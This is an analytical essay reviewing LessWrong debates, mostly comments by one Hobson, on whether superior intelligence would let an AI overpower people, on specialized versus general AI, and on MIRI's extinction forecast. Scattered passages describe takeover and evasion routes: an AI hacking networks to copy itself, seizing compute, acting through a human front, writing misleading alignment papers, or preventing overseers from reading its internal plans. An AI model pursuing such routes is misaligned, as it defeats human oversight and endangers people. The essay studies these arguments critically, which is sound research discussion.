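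Razied found the prompt somewhat reassuring because it presupposes that the paper exists, and an unaligned AI presumably would not waste time writing alignment papers. This is weak reassurance, since an unaligned AI would have a good reason to write one if it expected people to build their next system from it.

Hobson doubted that the date would work as intended. A model that generalized well might treat any text with a future date as fiction, because none of its training data was written after the year it was trained. It would then respond to the prompt with a story about a solution, and the mathematics in a story only has to look convincing. Treating the prompt as fiction would avoid Razied's imagined author, but it would also remove the reason for using a future date.

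### Heuristics that build an AI

Hobson and Byrnes discussed a model made of many kludges, crude heuristics that happened to work in training. Hobson argued that a sufficiently kludgy model would make another AI only if one of its heuristics led it to, and that those heuristics would then determine what kind of AI it made. He predicted that "GPT5", then a hypothetical successor to existing language models, would write some random AI that resembled something in its training data, rather than an AI to minimize errors in predicting text, which was how its own training had scored it. He also thought it would care more about the variable names than about what the program did.

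Byrnes expected that a pile of kludges would eventually lead an AI to reflect on itself, because self-reflection helps with almost any goal. He was thinking of a system that uses a model of the world to plan and keeps learning from the results of its actions, through reinforcement. Hobson's example was a text predictor, so they could both be right about their own cases. Byrnes added that the outcome would be hard to foresee or control. Designers could not simply install a preference for simplicity, and could only guess whether training had produced a "simplicity kludge" and whether it would be active when the AI examined itself. Byrnes thought it was possible to intervene and was working on how, but had no great ideas yet.

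Hobson's description of how GPT-5 would program proved wrong after OpenAI released the model in August 2025. Within a month, a developer who posts as sam b reported that it could usually test, debug and fix code from start to finish in a real codebase, which the rival models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had almost never managed. A model that attended mainly to variable names could not do this, because whether a test passes depends on what the program does.

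Later models completed much harder tasks. In February 2026 the programmer Max Woolf, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), described trying to make Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 fail by giving them complex tasks that would have taken Woolf months. The models kept doing them correctly. Writing a basic program to train a text predictor is a much smaller task. The following month, Willison (2026) records, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. This was mathematics rather than AI research, but the model had no existing solution to copy.

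These examples don't refute all of Hobson's prediction, because it was conditional. Hobson made an exception for heuristics for building AI, and training on programming tasks may supply them. Hobson described a route of this kind in 2025, noting that reinforcement learning works by trial and error and that it would be hard to train an AI researcher without letting it run arbitrary code. The examples also don't refute the claim about goals, because a person chose the task in each one. They are therefore no evidence that a model left to itself would build a successor to pursue the objective it was trained on.

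## Disputes about how much power intelligence gives an AI

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in a LessWrong essay that superior intelligence would not give an AI a decisive advantage over people who resisted it. Hobson replied in a series of comments, most of which quote a sentence or two of the essay and object to it.

### Planners against people with tools

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific research within a few decades. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone may build an AI that carries out strategies over several years. But they think the usual story is wrong to pit this AI against unaided humans, as in chess, because people defending a company or a country can use every tool they have, including other AIs. They therefore imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief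 executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI.

The human firm's AIs have what the essay calls short-term goals, such as winning a chess game, designing a bridge, or writing a program that meets a specification. People can judge the results of these on their own merits. A long-term goal, such as maximizing a company's value over a decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence before trying it. Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take over only if long-term AIs were far more powerful than short-term ones in several key domains, because otherwise people with short-term AIs could compete with the long-term ones.

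They doubt this mainly because of the limits of forecasting. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over days or weeks, but further ahead every model does about as well as a simple baseline. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, a mind gains little from following thousands of branching moves, because most of the branches are guesses.

They also expect long-term planners to be hard to train. Suppose an AI gets its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *d* of leading to a dead end. Then (1 − *d*)ᴴ of its attempts reach the reward. If *d* is 1%, about 37% of attempts reach a reward 100 steps away, but only about 1 in 23,000 reach one 1,000 steps away.

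Hobson's comments do not address the forecasting argument, but another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the relevant results from chaos theory apply to systems that stay within bounds, while resources and technology can keep growing for a long time. Barak answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future, which simple rules already capture, and that the rest is noise. A different commenter pointed out that an AI with no advantage at long plans could choose a short one, such as breaking into computer networks and copying itself widely, which unpredictability would do little to prevent.

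### Dogs, children and rocks

Barak and Edelman were skeptical that a very intelligent AI could manipulate people. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that an intelligence advantage has diminishing returns.

Hobson suggested trying to argue with a rock. A person is much smarter than a rock, but "The rock remains supremely unconvinced." Hobson argued that something without a sufficiently complex structure can't be convinced of anything, just as a simple analogue circuit can't run sophisticated malware. Dogs don't respond to philosophical arguments because they can't follow them.

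The rock is an extreme example that tests a general claim. The gap in intelligence is larger than with the dog or the child, and the failure to persuade is complete. If such a gap and failure were enough to show that intelligence is of little use in persuasion, the rock would be the best evidence for it. Nobody would accept that conclusion, so the dog and the child are poor evidence about adults, who can follow an argument or be taken in by a false promise. However, the example doesn't show that a superhuman persuader would do much better with adults than a skilled human does. Adults can also suspect a motive or ask a friend for advice, and Barak and Edelman could still hold that returns to intelligence diminish at that level.

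Hobson added that people do train dogs, over years, to do all sorts of things, and that someone reaching for a bone is hardly using humanity's full intellectual power. A company that uses statistics to get more clicks on its advertisements comes closer. A story about terrifying monsters inside the toy would probably work on the child, but it doesn't naturally come to mind because it might count as child abuse. Another commenter argued more simply that a person is better than another dog at getting a dog to give up a bone, because the person can distract it or offer a trade. This comparison is a better test than the rock because it changes the persuader and keeps the target the same.

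The same commenter, who had attended workshops on persuasion, added that some people are far better at it than others and that many find the skills hard because they have to keep several concepts in mind at once. The commenter thought the returns to intelligence might be diminishing but did not look negligible. This is one person's experience of differences among humans, so it is weak evidence of how far an AI could surpass the best of them.

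### Unreliable helpers

The essay's argument depends on short-term AIs serving their users well. Hobson supposed that the human and the long-term AI each have a copy of ChatGPT. ChatGPT is fickle and often fails to do what its user wants, which makes it significantly less useful to the human. The long-term AI might not have this problem if the same abilities were part of its own mind.

This would give the AI an edge only if its abilities were integrated. A long-term AI that called ChatGPT as a separate program would face the same unreliability. Hobson's objection is also weaker now than when Hobson made it, because developers have made models more reliable. Max Woolf, for example, found that models kept completing work that would have taken Woolf months.

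Woolf's experience also counts against the essay's pessimism about training, since work of that length has many steps at which a model could go wrong. But it isn't evidence of long-term planning as Barak and Edelman define it, because people can run a program to see whether it works, however long it took to write, which they can't do with a ten-year strategy.

A footnote to the essay describes a problem that better tools would not solve. People could lose their place in the imagined firm even if its AI engineers were perfectly reliable, as they seem to have done in chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero and the jump in engine strength that followed, presumably because the human would add nothing.

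Replying to another commenter, Hobson granted that AIs built for separate, well-defined tasks are useful, but thought their success was little evidence of how they would fare against powerful agents. Nobody yet knew how to build such agents, so people would use the narrow systems in the meantime even if the agents would easily beat them.

In a different discussion, Hobson doubted that people would notice a dangerous AI early or coordinate against it. Hobson asked what was stopping someone from firing a missile at GPT-4's servers. As far as Hobson knew, OpenAI had not published their location, because it considered its AI safe and useful and did not want anyone to attack them. An AI's owners may therefore protect it from everyone else. Barak and Edelman expect conflict among people who all have AI, but their comparison of two firms leaves out the people who would side with the AI's firm.

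### What leaders are good at

Barak and Edelman noted that companies and countries do not choose the most intelligent people available as their leaders. They cited Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives and politicians did worse than people in engineering, law and medicine, although the leaders' jobs paid more. They argued that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% on such tests. They also saw very limited evidence that leadership talent is as measurable or transferable as chess talent.

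Hobson replied that leadership talent is of course harder to measure than chess talent. Chess players start from the same position and can play thousands of games, whereas leadership plays out over years and no two leaders start from the same conditions. One would therefore expect weak evidence of leadership talent even if it were real and important. This answers the point about measurement but does not address the Swedish scores, which are measurements.

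Hobson also called lying to voters and shareholders "an intellectual skill of sorts". On this view, a business leader who knows little engineering still uses the brain to build hype and get away with financial misconduct. That is a fair warning against equating intelligence with technical knowledge, but it defines intelligence so broadly that almost any successful leader has it, while Barak and Edelman were making a claim about one particular ability. Their argument depends on whether an AI that is excellent at processing information would also be excellent at winning over voters and shareholders. Hobson's examples don't settle that, since they show only that deception takes some kind of intellect.

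Another commenter had a better answer to the Swedish data, arguing that if leaders need several qualities, selecting for the others lowers their average intelligence, even if intelligence is a sizable advantage at every level. Suppose success depends equally on ten independent traits, including intelligence. Someone three standard deviations above average on the total (roughly the top 0.1%) will on average be only 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above average on each trait, which is about the top sixth of the population. Someone else cited *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which analyzed the same Swedish data and found that more intelligent chief executives ran larger companies and earned more, though the effect was not very large.

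Barak thanked readers for "so many comments" and promised to read them, but neither he nor Edelman appears to have answered Hobson directly. Barak did discuss leadership with Kosoy. He accepted that talent exists but thought success also depended on fit, noting that Steve Jobs made Apple the world's largest company after failing at NeXT. Kosoy replied that one could say the same of a mathematician who proves one brilliant theorem and gets nowhere with another. Barak also argued that people would trust an AI to lead only if it were better than humans by a huge margin. Kosoy suggested that the AI could instead work through a human front.

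### Newton, Archimedes and a missing dimension

In the essay, Barak and Edelman claimed that individual intelligence has not been a bottleneck for humanity's achievements since the development of language. They wrote that Newton was not smarter than Archimedes but lived later and could build on more earlier work. The scientific revolution raised economic output about 10,000-fold, though people had the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors.

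Hobson called the claim surprising. Hobson argued that progress is a function of intelligence and other resources, and that Barak and Edelman were inferring the function's shape from cases where only the resources varied. If progress is *f*(*I*, *R*), where *I* is intelligence, *R* is resources and human intelligence is 1, then *f* = *R* and *f* = *I*·*R* fit history equally well, because *I* was always 1. For a mind with *I* = 10 and the same resources, the first function predicts no improvement and the second predicts ten times as much progress.

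This is the strongest of Hobson's replies to the essay. Comparing two people of similar intelligence can show that books and instruments matter, but it cannot show that more intelligence wouldn't. Human intelligence varies, so history provides more than a single line of data, but no data on minds smarter than the smartest human. Hobson's argument is consistent with both functions, though, so it gives no reason to expect the tenfold gain. Barak and Edelman can still argue that resources alone produced enormous progress, and that people with AI tools will have far more resources.

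They had another reason for thinking that individual minds matter less than the whole system. A simple computer that passes a certain threshold can compute anything any other computer can, given enough memory and time, and they suggested humanity passed a similar threshold with language. Kosoy pointed out that two such computers can still differ vastly in efficiency. Another post treated language as a confounding factor in comparisons between humans and animals. Hobson objected that communication is itself part of intelligence, since it "takes place in the brain not the kidneys." On that view, the rise of language is an example of better brains bringing a large gain in power.

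A related dispute is about how far an AI could improve itself. Barak and Edelman think there may be hard limits on what better software can do without more hardware. Elsewhere, Hobson guessed that with the right algorithm, the computing power and data used for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would be enough for a superhuman AI. Hobson also thought that an AI good at hacking might steal more computing power than the AI companies have, perhaps over 90% of the internet. Hobson offered no calculation for either estimate.

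### Who fixes the tap?

In 2025 Hobson returned to specialized AI in the comments on *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)*. The post predicts that most AI companies will give up on AGI and use reinforcement learning to train models for one task at a time. It argues that this method already works and that a company with a private dataset for its task is hard to copy. It also argues that such models are safer, because present-day models trained on defined tasks do roughly what their users and creators want.

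In a footnote, the post's author wrote that they could not think of a task that enough smart people could not complete by dividing it into subproblems. Hobson challenged this with the example of a separately trained plumber and electrician, neither of which can fix a tap that gives electric shocks. Even with both available, someone still has to work out that the fault in the plumbing is electrical. Another commenter supported the point with an engineer's account of design work, in which the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. Members of the engineer's ten-person teams constantly had to explain things to each other, and the engineer thought that a hundred people each spending a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

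These examples show that a specialist sometimes needs to understand a neighboring specialty, not that it needs to understand everything. A commenter raised a more direct threat to the business, arguing that training a language model on one task does not make it worse at others. They said a large AI company could therefore buy the data for every task and train one general model on all of it. The post's author conceded that big companies would dominate code generation, but expected specialized work to survive where a task needs a lot of unwritten knowledge, as self-driving cars did.

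So far the market has not moved in the direction the post described. In *Rethinking RL as a Service and the Position of RL Infrastructure*, Wang (2026) judged that selling reinforcement learning as a service was probably not a good business at the time. Wang thought most companies still got the best return from writing good prompts for leading general models, connecting those models to their own documents and building specialized agent software around them. This argument is based on cost and does not involve the gaps between specialties that Hobson described.

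Hobson also argues that a market which automates every task will automate the building of AGI. This is a stronger objection to the post's claim about safety than to its business forecast. According to the post itself, a chain of specialized models might create or assist a general intelligence, and specialization would only delay AGI. Hobson's argument therefore matters most if automated AI research arrives early, because the delay could then be short. No reply to Hobson appears in the thread.

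### Missing premises and unread forecasts

The other 2025 thread was about MIRI's *The Problem*, which makes a much darker forecast. *The Problem* argues that solving long-term problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that a capable AI pursuing almost any goal would treat people who might interfere as obstacles. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

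*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* contends that this argument throws away information. Suppose you want to guess how many children a stranger has. You could reason that the number is a nonnegative 32-bit integer, and that more than 99.9% of those exceed one million, so the stranger probably has over a million children. This reasoning replaces "a number of children" with the vaguer "an integer" and then uses only the vaguer description. According to the post, MIRI makes the same mistake when it starts with an AI that completes some long project, such as building football stadiums, redescribes it as a goal-directed agent, and concludes that it would probably try to eliminate threats because such agents generally do.

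One commenter replied with a bound. Let *B* stand for being a stadium builder, *G* for being goal-directed and *S* for leaving threats alone. If every stadium builder is goal-directed, then

P(*B* | *G*) ≤ P(*S* | *G*) / P(*S* | *B*).

If only 1% of goal-directed agents leave threats alone but half of stadium builders do, then stadium builders can make up at most 2% of goal-directed agents. The commenter thought AIs that complete long projects were too typical of goal-directed agents to be that rare. The post's author answered that any particular list of projects picks out a tiny share of all imaginable agents, so the 2% limit is easy to meet. The limit is correct, but the dispute can't be settled without specifying how to count the agents.

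MIRI links the two descriptions by arguing that the persistence that lets an AI work around unreliable suppliers would also let it work around people who try to stop it. According to the post, such a link is a separate hypothesis that needs its own defense and is doubtful.

Hobson commented that almost any argument about alignment failure has to assume that the programmers did not make a giant last-minute breakthrough, because alignment is probably solvable in theory but nobody has solved it. He is right, and an argument can leave a premise unstated without being fallacious. But the post's author objects to a different premise and thinks it is false. MIRI is also fairly open about the assumption Hobson mentions, since it predicts extinction if researchers use anything like the field's current understanding or methods. And a probability of extinction above 90% without government action leaves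 less than 10% for all the ways of avoiding it, including a breakthrough.

The post suggests that developers could train a stadium-building AI in a detailed simulation of a city and watch how it behaves there. If the simulation was good enough for the AI to learn the job, it would probably behave similarly in the real world. In his second comment, Hobson answered "Yes", but went on to describe a different simulation, the forecast that a smart AI would make inside itself before doing competent harm. Developers would have to find and decode that forecast, whereas the training simulation is designed for them to watch. At worst, Hobson wrote, the whole AI might be like one big encrypted black box.

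Hobson gave three reasons why people might not read the forecast in time: it might be hard to understand, the AI might consider too many actions, or the AI might already have done something harmful to prevent them from reading it. The third reason cannot explain why people failed to stop the first harmful act, because the AI would have forecast that act too, before anything had stopped people from reading, so one of the other two must explain it. Hobson also saw a risk in reading the forecast successfully, because if it contained information that would be dangerous for people to have in the future, reading it would make that information dangerous now.
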